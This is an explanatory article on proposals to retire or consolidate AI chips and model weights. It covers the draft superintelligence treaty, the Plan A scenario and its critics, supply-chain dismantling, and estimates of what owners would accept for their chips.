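# Voluntary schemes to retire AI chips and model weights

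## What it means to retire compute or model weights

In a voluntary retirement scheme for AI, a government, a treaty body or a group of companies would pay or persuade owners to destroy AI chips or delete trained AI models, and owners could refuse. There is no known example. Governments have run such programmes for guns, old cars, fishing boats and power stations, and a handful of writers on AI policy have sketched something similar for chips. The idea appeals to people who think AI development is going too fast, because fewer chips means less capacity to build dangerous systems and because asking owners is easier than forcing them. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, accepts that asking owners to submit their chips is politically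 easier but considers it too weak to rely on.

### Chips, weights and compute

An AI model is software that has learned patterns from data. It consists of layers of simple connected units, and each connection has a strength, called its weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes a mistake. Training produces a file of numbers called the model weights, with hundreds of billions or even trillions of numbers for a large model. Anyone with this file and enough chips can run the model. Some developers keep the file to themselves and sell access to the model over the internet. Others release open-weight models, whose files anyone can download.

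Training a model takes much more computation than producing a single answer with it. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 independent experts, the first and most computationally intensive stage of training takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of chips. Running the finished model, called inference, uses chips to work out answers without changing the weights. But a popular service produces an enormous number of answers, and the newer "reasoning" models need more computation for each because they write out intermediate steps before they reply. An owner who gives up chips therefore gives up some capacity for both training and inference.

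An AI chip is a processor built for this work, such as Nvidia's data-centre GPUs or Google's TPUs. Compute is the capacity to run the calculations, which here mostly means the chips that supply it. The usual unit is the H100-equivalent, the capacity of one Nvidia H100. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Sales Data Explorer*, from a research group that tracks computing trends, put the world total above 15 million H100-equivalents in January 2026. That total is the stock. The inflow is what chipmakers add in each period, and by the count in Epoch AI's *Data Insights* for October 2026 it doubles every nine months. (Epoch compares chips by their peak speed in 8-bit arithmetic, whereas Scher and colleagues define the unit by 16-bit arithmetic, so the two counts can disagree about a particular chip.)

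A second unit, the FLOP, is one arithmetic operation, and the size of a training run is its total number of FLOP. Scher and colleagues calculate how long a run takes on H100s at half their peak 8-bit speed. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴, while 100,000 reach 10²⁴ in under three hours. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. Removing chips therefore slows a given training run, eventually to the point where nobody would bother, but doesn't make it impossible. The draft treaty defines any set of AI chips above 16 H100-equivalents (worth around $500,000 in 2025) as a "covered chip cluster", which has to sit in a declared and monitored facility.

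### What counts as retirement

Retiring a chip or a copy of a model's weights means making it permanently unusable. Surrendering it means handing it to an authority, which may destroy it but may also store or monitor it. People easily mistake several other things for retirement, most of which do not reduce the stock of chips or weights.

Storing a chip in a locked warehouse prevents its use as effectively as crushing it, but only while the chip stays there. Scher and colleagues worry about "breakout", in which a country abandons the agreement and rushes to build superintelligence before anyone can stop it. This could happen quickly if the chips still existed. If governments had decommissioned both the chips and the supply chain behind them, the country might need a decade or more to rebuild. Destroying the chips but leaving the factories running would delay it much less. Scher and colleagues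 still chose to let the chips exist, partly to preserve the use of today's AI and partly because they thought this was more politically viable.

The draft treaty instead calls for chips to be consolidated at monitored sites. Large data centres stay where they are, under private ownership, and admit inspectors. Owners of smaller clusters may have to ship their chips to a larger facility and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do. Consolidation can restrict what people do with compute without removing any of it.

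For models, the confusion comes from the industry's own use of the word "retired". In Anthropic's *Model deprecations*, which lists the status of its Claude models, a "retired" model is one that customers can no longer use. Requests to it return an error, but the weights still exist. In *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation*, Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists, so that it can bring old models back. Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* gives 5 January 2026 as that model's retirement date, under the same commitment to preserve weights. "Withdrawal" is a better word for this. Withdrawing a model doesn't reduce compute either, since Anthropic's stated reason for doing it is to free capacity for new models. The date can also differ between platforms, because partners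 that offer Claude models, such as Amazon Bedrock, set their own.

Ordinary scrapping makes a chip unusable, but paying owners to scrap chips they would have scrapped anyway doesn't reduce the stock any further. Such payments lack what economists call additionality, the part of what owners surrender that would otherwise have stayed in use. Paying for broken chips can still make sense, because someone might otherwise repair them. The draft treaty treats broken and surplus chips as working chips until officials certify their destruction, and Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy broken ones at a reduced price for this reason.

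### What counts as voluntary

A scheme is voluntary if an owner can decline it without penalty. This definition is harder to apply to real programmes because they combine offers with threats.

The clearest case of a voluntary scheme is a buyback that pays owners for the items they surrender and doesn't penalize those who refuse. Suppose a government offers $20,000 for any working H100. Each owner has a reservation price, the lowest payment they would accept for a chip. Owners whose reservation price is below $20,000 sell, and the others keep their chips. The surplus is the chips or weights that a scheme could obtain this way at a price it can afford. A scheme that adds incentives such as cheap electricity is still voluntary, as long as owners who refuse don't lose anything they already had.

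Compensation that comes with a ban is different from a purely voluntary offer. Canada prohibited a range of what it calls assault-style firearms in 2020, 2024 and 2025, and set up a programme to compensate the owners. When it opened the programme to individuals, the Government of Canada (2026) described participation as voluntary but compliance with the law as mandatory. Owners who decline the money must deactivate the gun at their own expense, give it to the police without compensation, or export it, and they risk prosecution if they do none of these by the deadline. The Government of Canada's *Firearms compensation program for businesses closes* (2026), a progress notice from June, counts over 142,000 firearms declared, collected or destroyed, but reports only about 12,000 as destroyed. Even if all of them are eventually destroyed, the figure is weak evidence for what a purely voluntary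 offer would achieve, because the owners were going to lose lawful possession whether or not they took the money.

A scheme that pays owners this year, ahead of a ban scheduled for next year, is also compulsory, with a grace period. If the ban is only a rumour, the scheme is still voluntary, but owners who believe the rumour will accept less, and anyone who later copies the scheme without the rumour should expect to pay more. The extreme case is compensated seizure, in which the owner is paid but has no choice. Scher and colleagues point out that the US government could take chips under the Fifth Amendment, which requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use.

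An amnesty, finally, is a promise not to prosecute people who surrender things they held unlawfully. It matters for AI because of smuggling: Scher and colleagues think it likely that smugglers have already brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China. Is an amnesty voluntary? The holder who ignores it does face a penalty, but it is the penalty they faced before. An amnesty for chips that were illegal all along removes a cost of coming forward and adds no cost to staying away, so it seems fair to count it as voluntary, if only just. Canada's amnesty fails this test. It protects people who bought their guns legally, while they comply with a ban that the same government brought in. (Because the Supreme Court of Canada has agreed to hear a challenge to the 2020 prohibition, that protection now lasts until 90 days after the court rules.)

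### Why chips and weights behave differently

Chips are unusually easy to control. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four reasons: large clusters are easy to detect, an owner or a state can exclude others from using a chip, chips can be counted, and few companies make them. Exclusion and counting matter most for retirement. Two people cannot use the same chip for different work at full speed, and destroying a chip reduces the stock by one. If the stock is 15 million H100-equivalents and owners destroy 15,000, the total falls by 0.1%. That reduction is small, but it doesn't depend on what anyone else does with the remaining chips.

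Retiring some copies of a model's weights doesn't make the model less available, because any remaining copy works just as well and its holder can make more. A scheme that retires 99 per cent of the chips it targets removes 99 per cent of their compute. But if 100 holders each have one copy of a model, and each gives it up with probability 0.99 independently of the others, the chance that every copy is retired is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. With 1,000 holders, it is roughly 1 in 23,000. Real holders don't decide independently, so the exact figures mean little, but one holder who is certain to refuse reduces the chance to zero.

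*International AI Safety Report 2026* and *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a study of how governments handle open-weight models, both describe these models as impossible to recall once released, which is close to the consensus view. According to NTIA, the US agency that advises the president on telecommunications, a hosting site such as Hugging Face can take the file down, but people who already have it can pass it on by other means. The French company Mistral AI released one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system with no central server to shut down.

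Deleting copies of a model may still achieve something even if other copies survive. A commentary in Tech Policy Press argues that a US ban could reach the hosting platforms and cloud companies on which most people depend, and that a model driven underground would be unattractive to ordinary firms and users. A voluntary scheme would have less leverage than a ban, but under either one a model can survive and still be hard to get. Access to chips also limits what people can do with a surviving copy. Scher and colleagues accept that nobody can stop people from using weights that are already public, but they think it feasible to stop people from substantially modifying those models, because that much further training needs a lot of compute.

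Deleting every copy of a model doesn't fully retire it either, because someone with the data, the method and the chips could train its equal. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the number of operations needed to reach a given level of ability has been falling about threefold each year.

### The argument in five premises

The case that voluntary retirement can shrink the stock comes down to five claims. The first four apply to chips and weights alike.

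1. Owners will give up some of the stock at a price the scheme can pay. This is false if every chip or model is worth more to its owner than any realistic offer, so that there is no surplus.
2. What they give up would otherwise have been in use, and nobody replaces it. This is false if owners hand in dead or idle items, or spend the payment on new ones.
3. Owners keep taking part although their rivals may not. This is false if each of them drops out for fear of falling behind the ones who never joined.
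4. The scheme reaches enough of the stock, including what no register lists. This is false if the part it misses is large enough, by itself, for whatever the scheme was supposed to prevent.
5. For weights, the copies given up are all the copies. This is false if one usable copy survives anywhere.

A scheme can look successful even when premise 2 fails. Suppose an owner surrenders 100 chips, 60 of which would have been scrapped anyway, and uses the payment to buy 20 new ones of the same kind. The scheme destroys 100 chips but leaves the stock only 20 smaller than it would otherwise have been.

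In premises 3 and 4, Scher and colleagues argue against voluntary schemes. They expect some actors to refuse and even the willing ones to distrust one another: China will assume that the United States is hiding chips, and vice versa. They also maintain that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. If so, a scheme's reach (the share of the whole relevant stock, registered or not, that it brings in) can be high and still insufficient. A scheme that brought in 99 per cent of 15 million H100-equivalents would leave out 150,000, and 100,000 are enough for a 10²⁴ FLOP training run in an afternoon. That remainder is acceptable to someone who only wants to slow AI development somewhat, but not to someone who wants to make sure that nobody anywhere trains a particular kind of system.

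## Proposals to buy, store or destroy AI chips

Scher and colleagues don't think a treaty can depend on volunteers, but they want governments to pay some chip owners. An appendix to their draft describes eleven ways to find AI chips and bring them under monitoring, including "storage and compensation programs". A government could buy chips and install them in a monitored facility. Alternatively, owners could keep ownership of their chips and house them in such a facility, perhaps in return for subsidised electricity. Governments could also buy broken chips at a reduced price and destroy them.

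Only the payments for broken chips lead to retirement. A working chip that the government buys keeps running in a different building, because the aim is to know where the chips are. To shrink the stock, the government would have to destroy working chips it had just bought, and a finance ministry would probably be reluctant to approve that.

The draft also forbids owners to destroy chips without official oversight, an approved method and a destruction certificate, and they may not salvage or resell the parts without permission. An owner who could destroy chips in private could also hide them and claim to have destroyed them. Discarded hardware can also be put to new uses. Changes in cryptocurrency mining left hundreds of thousands of specialised graphics cards at risk of becoming obsolete, and *Exploration of Cryptocurrency Mining-Specific GPUs in AI Applications* (2025) tested whether they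 could still do AI work, partly to ease the shortages that US export controls had caused in mainland China.

### Which owners the payments would reach

Scher and colleagues rate each of their eleven methods for each cluster size, once for a government searching its own territory and once for other countries checking on that search. The table shows their ratings for payments and how long a cluster of each size would take to do a training run of 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold above which the draft bans training.

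| Cluster size (H100-equivalents) | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Authorities register it by | Payments, domestic search | Payments, international checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 2.8 hours | Day 1 | No rating | Somewhat useful |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Day 1 | No rating | Somewhat useful |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 | Somewhat useful | Somewhat useful |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
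| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 | Very useful | Somewhat useful |
| 1 | 32 years | Never | No rating | No rating |

The domestic ratings make sense. The government doesn't need to offer the owner of a 10,000-chip site an incentive to reveal it, because satellites can spot it. But 16 chips fit in an office, and at that size Scher and colleagues rate only four methods as very useful: compulsory reporting, payments, sting operations and monitoring of the black market.

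They also expect payment programmes to account for "a large fraction of the total domestic consolidation effort". This is hard to reconcile with their claim that relatively few facilities house the vast majority of AI chips, unless "effort" refers to the number of owners that officials have to deal with. Suppose that 5,000 owners have 50 H100s each. Dealing with them all would take a great deal of work, but together they have only 250,000 chips, less than 2 per cent of a stock of 15 million. Buying these chips could still matter for safety, because someone who gathered them in one place could do a prohibited training run in little more than an hour. The draft bars owners from combining small sets into a large one.

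Anyone with more than 16 H100-equivalents would have to move them to a monitored facility whether or not the government paid, so the "very useful" rating doesn't support a purely voluntary scheme. The payment is compensation for a rule, as it is for Canadian gun owners. People with fewer chips could refuse, but Scher and colleagues don't rate payments for a single chip and don't expect authorities ever to register one.

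The deadlines in the draft are also somewhat inconsistent. The treaty text gives each country 120 days to find and consolidate every covered cluster, but the appendix allows two years for the smallest ones, whose owners are among those meant to be paid. An owner with two years to decide can hold out for a better offer, so a government that wants to buy chips cheaply would do better with the shorter deadline.

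### Whether rivals would believe the count

A payment programme would give foreign governments some help, because the host country could share its inventory of the chips that came in. But the host country compiles that inventory itself, and a rival has no reason to assume that it is complete. Scher and colleagues expect this distrust to undermine a voluntary scheme. It could also cause the whole agreement to collapse. Inspectors can't settle the matter from a distance, because they need to know where a chip is before they can verify how it is being used. Remote checks are at an early stage, and an owner could decline the firmware update they require.

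Some owners would surely refuse to take part, as Scher and colleagues also predict. How much that matters depends on who they are, because a university that keeps 50 chips poses a very different problem from an army that keeps 50,000.

The distrust also seems real, but compulsion wouldn't remove it. If Washington ordered every American owner to register, Beijing could still suspect it of exempting a secret government project. Scher and colleagues recognise this, and their draft lets the United States and China each verify the other's compliance independently. A rival would need a trustworthy count of existing chips to compare with the number handed in. Sales records from chipmakers and server companies could supply much of that count, since even classified projects probably bought their chips through traceable channels at some point. The comparison would work just as well if owners surrendered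 their chips voluntarily. Somebody would still need legal powers to obtain the records and inspect the sites they point to, so a scheme meant to reassure rivals might have to combine voluntary surrender with compulsory disclosure.

Scher and colleagues' argument also concerns chips that owners submit for monitoring. A destroyed chip is easier to trust than a monitored one, because inspectors who have watched a chip being shredded never have to check on it again. However, destroying the submitted chips gives no assurance about chips that owners did not submit.

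### Plan A and the hidden remainder

People who want to slow AI down disagree about how much hidden compute is too much. In July 2026 a team of forecasters led by Daniel Kokotajlo published Plan A, a detailed scenario in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* presents the plan as a recommendation, not a prediction. The two governments take joint control of new chips, track down the existing ones and move them to data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. All of these measures are compulsory. Under the rules listed in Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State*, anyone who buys AI chips has to register, submit to inspections and get permission before reselling them.

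*Introducing Plan A*, an Astral Codex Ten blog post by Scott Alexander, who contributed some writing to the plan, says the planners think they can find 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If the total stock were 15 million H100-equivalents, the missing 1.5 per cent would be 225,000. By the arithmetic in the draft treaty, these could complete a prohibited training run in about 75 minutes. But according to the post, the planners calculate that a secret project with the hidden chips would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems do the work of improving AI and progress becomes extremely fast.

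The two groups use different tests. Scher and colleagues set a low limit on training because nobody knows what scale is dangerous, so any hidden cluster that can exceed the limit is a breach. The planners ask how long a secret project would take to pull ahead of legal projects that have nearly all the world's chips. A scheme that misses 1.5 per cent of the stock therefore fails the treaty's test but passes the planners'. However, *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the planners, still puts the risk that a covert project overtakes the agreement, or is on course to do so, at around 20 per cent.

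### Cold storage

Plan A holds back software progress and lets the amount of compute grow enormously, rather than shrinking the stock of chips. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, by one of the plan's co-authors, gives two main reasons. Guards can keep chips away from a secret project, whereas algorithms leak. Developers with plenty of compute can also use methods that are safer but less efficient, such as having models reason in readable text instead of "neuralese", an internal code that people can't follow.

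A country could break the agreement and use the chips to race ahead. To guard against this, the planners propose "mutually assured compute destruction". The United States would build its new data centres in Mongolia, next to China, and China would build its own in Canada. Neither country could defend its chips against the other, but each could destroy its own before they were captured. Both would then fall back on "cold storage", a smaller stock of chips, agreed on in advance, that would roughly preserve the balance of power from before the deal.

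In the scenario for 2040, the United States has 35 per cent of the world's compute, China has 20 per cent and other countries have 45 per cent. *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, a critique by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, puts the United States' share of cold storage at 80 per cent, China's at 8 per cent and other countries' at 12 per cent. If the United States and China lost all their compute outside cold storage, China would go from having more than half as much compute as the United States to having a tenth as much.

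Cold storage is therefore nearly the opposite of retirement, because it is meant to let the owner take the chips out again. It might still make large-scale destruction easier to negotiate, because a government that keeps a guaranteed reserve has less to fear from giving up the rest. The same might be true of a company.

Storage is fairly easy to check. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a data centre could unplug its AI chips while other machines keep running, and that cameras or visiting inspectors could confirm this. If AI chips need noticeably more power or cooling than the other machines, inspectors might be able to check from outside. But the checks have to continue for as long as the chips exist.

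### Whether idle compute is dangerous

Forethought compares the growing stock of chips in Plan A to dry tinder. The plan is supposed to make an intelligence explosion less likely, but if it fails, the extra chips will make the explosion much faster. The planners estimate that ten times as much compute makes it about five times as fast. Forethought calculates from one of the plan's supplements that compute grows about a hundredfold between 2030 and 2033, and about another hundredfold by 2040. If the agreement collapsed in 2033, the explosion would be about 25 (5²) times as fast as in 2030. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 (5⁴) times as fast. An explosion that would have taken a year in 2030 would take about two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040.

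The number of companies and countries with enough chips to start an intelligence explosion also grows during the 2030s. Each has a reason to start one first if it fears that another is about to.

Forethought doubts that governments would carry out the mutual destruction that is meant to remove the temptation to cheat. If the United States breaks the agreement, China can destroy the American data centres and lose its own, or it can keep its data centres and join the race. Destruction has an immediate and enormous cost, and it doesn't help China win, because the United States may already have copied its improved models elsewhere. The two countries would also have to destroy each other's chip factories and automated industry, or the one that cheated could quickly rebuild. Forethought expects overwhelming pressure against this, given that Nvidia has already lobbied successfully against export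 controls on its chips.

*Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A*, written by one of the plan's co-authors, accepts much of this. It concedes that a failed slowdown with too many chips could easily be riskier than no slowdown, and cites a colleague's estimate that an international slowdown has about a 50 per cent chance of breaking down or seriously degrading within ten years. It remains disputed whether the safety benefits of extra compute are worth that risk. That depends partly on how bad the outlook is without the plan. If an intelligence explosion is 99 per cent likely to kill everyone anyway, Forethought notes, making it faster does little extra harm. But building the chips could be a terrible mistake if a shortage would otherwise have prevented the explosion altogether and the risk of extinction is only 10 per cent.

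Forethought leans towards starting with a ban on new AI data centres and chip factories and letting software improve slowly. Governments that later changed their minds could build more chips, although that would take a while. If they built the chips first and then found that they couldn't control them, they would have to destroy many valuable data centres, which people would be very reluctant to do. Delay would also make a voluntary scheme harder, because owners ask a higher price as their chips become more valuable to them. If the scheme starts only once the danger is obvious, few owners may be willing to sell.

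Still, this is mainly an argument against building new chips, and it supports retiring existing ones much less strongly. If the planners' rule of thumb also worked in reverse, which is very uncertain, retiring a tenth of the world's AI chips would make a one-year explosion last about four weeks longer. Retiring half would make it last 19 to 20 months. Preventing a hundredfold increase would have a much larger effect than either.

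Inspectors can also account for a smaller stock of chips more easily. To rule out a hidden cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents in a stock of 15 million, they have to account for about 99.3 per cent of it. If the stock were a hundred times larger, they would need to account for 99.993 per cent.

### Dismantling the supply chain

Some people want to go further than a ban on new construction. In a discussion of Plan A, one commenter suggested a variant, "Plan A*", that relies mainly on heavy restrictions on the supply of compute, and guessed that in many cases this would gain 15 to 30 years. AI Futures Project told another critic in the same discussion that "Plan S", its own sketch of a complete shutdown, might even be better than Plan A.

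In April 2026, the AI researcher David Krueger made the most direct proposal for retirement. He wants governments to dismantle the whole supply chain for advanced AI chips, including the chips and the factories that make them. He thinks this is feasible because the supply chain relies on so few companies. TSMC in Taiwan makes nearly all of the most advanced chips, and it depends on machines that only ASML in the Netherlands produces. Governments would buy out the companies involved and buy back unaccounted-for chips from anyone who handed them over, "perhaps with a big mark-up". Krueger expects countries to check on one another and accepts that they might need to monitor former industry workers.

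The buyouts probably wouldn't be voluntary in practice, since a government that has decided to close an industry won't let a company decline. The buyback for unaccounted-for chips is closer to voluntary. Someone whose chips appear in no record can ignore the offer at little risk, so the price has to be high enough to make selling attractive, which is presumably why Krueger suggests a mark-up.

Paying more than the market price for chips only makes sense if the factories have already closed. If a new H100 costs $31,000 and the government pays $45,000 for each one handed in, anyone can make a $14,000 profit by buying a new chip and handing it over, for as long as new chips are on sale. The government would end up paying the industry to make chips that are then destroyed. Krueger's plan avoids this because it also shuts down production, but a government that adopted only the buyback would have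 this problem.

A harder problem is that destroying most of the world's chips would make the remaining ones more valuable. At present, a secret cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents gives its owner little advantage over rivals who share 15 million. If governments destroyed all but 500,000 of those, the same cluster would be a fifth as large as the law-abiding owners' remaining stock. Owners would therefore be more tempted to hide chips as more were destroyed. Krueger accepts that any effort will miss some chips, and argues that it will miss more the longer governments wait.

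### Trading in old chips

Governments could also offer to swap old AI chips for new ones with built-in controls. Nobody seems to have published a detailed proposal for this, although other plans contain most of the parts. Scher and colleagues mention an option in which every new chip has a hardware lock and stops working unless several governments keep approving it. According to Astral Codex Ten, chips under Plan A would eventually have cryptographic software that let either the United States or China halt them. Existing chips don't have these locks. Engineers might be able to add them to some, but they would have to find the chips first, unless owners brought them in for a trade-in.

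A trade-in doesn't reduce the total amount of compute. If the government replaces each old chip with a newer, faster one, the total goes up. If it instead provides only enough new chips to match the owner's existing computing capacity, the total stays the same, but the new chips have a lock that lets someone switch them off. The government would have to destroy the old chips, because otherwise they could end up with a buyer who prefers them because they have no lock.

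The owner also has to want the new chip. It may use less electricity and come with a warranty, but other people, possibly including a foreign government, could turn it off. A company that runs a chatbot for its customers might accept this for a modest discount. The chips most important to replace belong to people who bought them to keep their work out of any government's reach, and those owners would probably refuse at any price.

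## How much compute is surplus, and what it would cost

The first premise is that some owners would give up their chips for a price a scheme could pay. That depends mostly on how much the chips can earn, and in 2026 even old chips earn a lot.

### The size of the stock

The January figure of 15 million H100-equivalents is out of date. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts the total sold by the end of 2025 at around 20 million. Not all of those chips were running, because buyers need weeks or months to install them. If installation takes one quarter, about 16 million H100-equivalents were in operation at the end of the year. If it takes two, about 12 million were.

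The total has probably doubled since then. According to Voronoi's *Ranked The Companies That Sell the Most AI Chips*, the main chip designers shipped about 4.5 million H100-equivalents in the last quarter of 2025. If quarterly additions kept growing about 2.5 times a year, the rate Epoch AI has found since 2024, chipmakers added about 22 million more in the first three quarters of 2026, for a total of about 42 million at the end of September. This is an extrapolation, but it is consistent with a headline in Epoch AI's *AI chips* that compute capacity is growing 2.6 times in a year. Applying that rate to the roughly 16 million sold by September 2025 also gives about 42 million.

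If the inflow keeps doubling every nine months, the stock will eventually grow at the same rate, because recent additions make up most of it. The stock grew somewhat faster in 2025, when it tripled. Some signs suggest that growth has slowed further since 2024, but they aren't statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

Chipmakers rarely publish how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI estimates sales. For Nvidia, it splits the company's AI computing revenue among chip models, using what executives tell investors, and then divides each model's revenue by an estimated price. Epoch's *Methodology* compares the results with a public statement by Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang. He said that by October 2025 the company had shipped 4 million Hopper chips (the H100 and H200) and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips, excluding China. Epoch's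 method gives 4.3 million and 2.5 million.

That is fairly close, but the estimates for other companies are weaker, especially for Amazon's chips. In Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales*, the top of a typical 90 per cent confidence interval is about twice the bottom. The count also leaves out smaller chip designers and doesn't subtract scrapped chips, though scrapping matters little while the stock is growing this fast.

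### Who owns which chips

A few companies own most of the world's AI compute. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) estimates that Google had about 25 per cent of it at the end of 2025, or 5 million H100-equivalents. Google, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together had 71 per cent, up from 63 per cent in early 2024. Chinese companies had just over 5 per cent, not counting smuggled chips.

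OpenAI and Anthropic, by contrast, used about 1.7 million and 1.2 million H100-equivalents respectively at the end of 2025 and rented almost all of them from cloud companies, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). A scheme to retire these chips would therefore mostly be buying them from cloud companies. A cloud company can't destroy a chip that it has promised to a customer for the next two years, and if the chip is collateral for a loan, the lender will want a say too.

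The split by generation matters more for the price. Nvidia's chips supplied about two-thirds of the compute at the end of 2025, or roughly 13 million H100-equivalents. Hopper chips accounted for about 4.3 million of this. Quarterly sales in Epoch AI's chip data add up to about 900,000 A100s, Nvidia's best chip before Hopper, sold since the start of 2022. Each has less than a third of the capacity of an H100, so together they come to only 280,000 H100-equivalents. Reduced versions of Nvidia's chips for the Chinese market add a few hundred thousand. That leaves about 8 million for Blackwell, which had been on sale for little more than a year. Google's TPUs supplied almost 4 million H100-equivalents of the remaining third of the compute.

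The old chips that owners might be happy to get rid of are numerous but provide very little of the world's compute. All the A100s sold since 2022 amount to 1.4 per cent of the world's stock of compute at the end of 2025, and less than 1 per cent in late 2026.

### What an owner would accept

The reservation price is the least an owner would accept to give up a chip. It equals the rent the chip would earn over the rest of its life plus its second-hand value at the end, minus the cost of power and upkeep and the value of the space and electricity that giving it up would free.

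Rents are easier to find than second-hand prices. *AI칩 품귀에 엔비디아 구형 H100도 귀해져⋯임대료 22%↑* (정, 2026) reports that on 7 September 2026 an H100 rented for $3.28 an hour on the trading platform Ornn, and a B200, a Blackwell chip, for $6.75. The table uses these rents to estimate what each chip would earn. It assumes that tenants rent the chip 80 per cent of the time, that electricity costs 8 cents per kilowatt-hour, and that staff, repairs and space cost another 40 cents an hour. A data centre draws about twice as much power as its chips alone, so the H100 needs 1.4 kilowatts and the B200 about 2. The table also assumes that rents fall by a quarter each year, since new chips have historically become about 30 per cent more cost-effective annually.

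| | H100 bought in 2023 | B200 bought in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Rent per hour | $3.28 | $6.75 |
| Average income per hour | $2.62 | $5.40 |
| Electricity per hour | $0.11 | $0.16 |
| Other running costs per hour | $0.40 | $0.40 |
| Net income in the first year | $18,500 | $42,400 |
| Remaining life | 2 years | 4 years |
| Net income over remaining life | $31,000 | $110,000 |

These totals ignore interest and any resale value. They also credit the chip with revenue that partly pays for the server, the network and the building around it. Even so, a three-year-old H100 can be expected to earn about as much as it cost new. Epoch estimates that the average price of an H100 was about $31,000 in 2023.

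A sensible owner would give up a chip for enough money to replace it and cover the income lost while waiting for the new one. For a B200, the scheme would therefore have to pay less than $110,000, since Epoch puts the chip's 2025 price at between $33,000 and $42,000. Nvidia's customers spent about $48 billion on its main AI chips in the last quarter of 2025 and got almost 3 million H100-equivalents, which works out to about $16,000 each. If a replacement takes six months to arrive, the owner of an H100 also loses $9,000 in rent, so the least the owner would accept is about $25,000.

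The $25,000 is a rough figure because rents vary so much. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) puts the H100's hourly rent in mid-October at $2.74 in an index of actual transactions and at a median of $3.53 in advertised offers. The H100 in the table would earn about $25,000 over its remaining life at $2.74, and about $34,000 at $3.53. 聯合新聞網's *算力仍缺、輝達舊款GPU 租賃價不降反升* puts the rent in January at slightly under $2, at which the same calculation gives less than $16,000. A government that set its budget in January would have been badly short of money by the autumn.

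Company accounts are no better as a guide. A firm that writes off an H100 evenly over six years would now value a chip from 2023 at about $15,000. The investor Michael Burry has accused the big technology companies of overstating how long their chips last. If he is right, even $15,000 is too high, but current rents suggest otherwise. Asianet Newsable's *NVDA Stock Ticks Higher Overnight* reports an analysis by the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, in which rents for every chip were 9 to 143 per cent higher than six-year depreciation would imply. Andreessen Horowitz invests in AI companies and would presumably like this to be true, but the other rent figures support it. Few owners would accept a scheme that offered them the book value of their chips.

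### When the space is worth more than the chip

Some owners might sell their old chips for less because they need the electricity for newer ones. By the figures in the table, a B200 earns about $2.40 per hour for each kilowatt of the site's power, after costs, and an H100 earns about $1.50. If a data centre can't get more power from the grid, its owner could replace ten H100s with seven B200s, which use the same amount of power, and earn about $110,000 more in the first year. The new chips would cost about $260,000. This is a reasonable investment but not a compelling one, so the owner might run the old chips for another year or two.

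The case for replacing A100s is stronger. All the A100s sold since 2022, with the equipment around them, would draw about 700 megawatts. The same power would run about half a million H100s, which together have nearly twice as much compute as all those A100s.

Once an owner has decided to remove old chips from a data center, a scheme doesn't have to cover what they would have earned there. It only has to offer more than the next-best buyer, though that buyer will still value the chips if it has spare power and can't get new ones. Old chips will therefore be expensive if the industry is mainly short of chips, and cheap if it is mainly short of power, because they use more power than new chips for the same work.

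In 2026 the shortage of chips seems to have been the stronger of the two. Rents rose even for the A100, which is six years old. New hardware has also become more expensive. The New Indian Express' *NVIDIA GPU price rise pushes up AI infrastructure costs* reports that a workstation chip Nvidia launched at about $8,565 in March 2025 now sells for $16,000. The increase is partly due to a memory shortage, which the research firm TrendForce expects to last through 2027.

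### Broken and superseded chips

Broken chips are the cheapest to buy, and a scheme could probably collect many of them for close to their scrap value, but destroying them removes very little compute. Epoch estimates that an Nvidia chip typically lasts between three and six years. At the end of 2026, only chips sold before 2024 will be at least three years old. They amount to about 1.6 million H100-equivalents, or 4 per cent of the stock, and most of them probably still work. Some newer chips will have failed early, but operators seldom publish their failure rates. If one chip in twenty broke down beyond repair each year, about 1.5 million H100-equivalents would fail in 2026.

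"Superseded" chips still work well, but better ones exist. Chips at the top of the industry are superseded quickly. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) reports a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model trained on it, where frontier models are the largest and most advanced of their time. Counting all notable models, the median was closer to two years.

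Developers can still use chips they no longer want for training to serve users, and many large clusters still run on older chips. In December 2025, a year after Blackwell chips went on sale, the US think tank IFP counted 18 of the world's 20 most powerful publicly documented clusters as running mainly on the older Hopper chips. Owners will not destroy a chip that is no longer the best for a token payment while they can rent it out for $3 an hour.

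### Idle chips and half-empty data centres

Some chips sit in warehouses because their owners can't power them until the grid has enough capacity or someone builds a new power station. Nobody seems to know how many there are. Epoch calculated the gap between the 20 million H100-equivalents sold by the end of 2025 and the 12 to 16 million in operation by assuming a delay of one or two quarters between sale and use. Most of that delay is ordinary installation, so the gap doesn't show how many chips lack power. The cloud company CoreWeave said in May 2025 that it needed about three months to install new hardware, and later that year that it needed only weeks.

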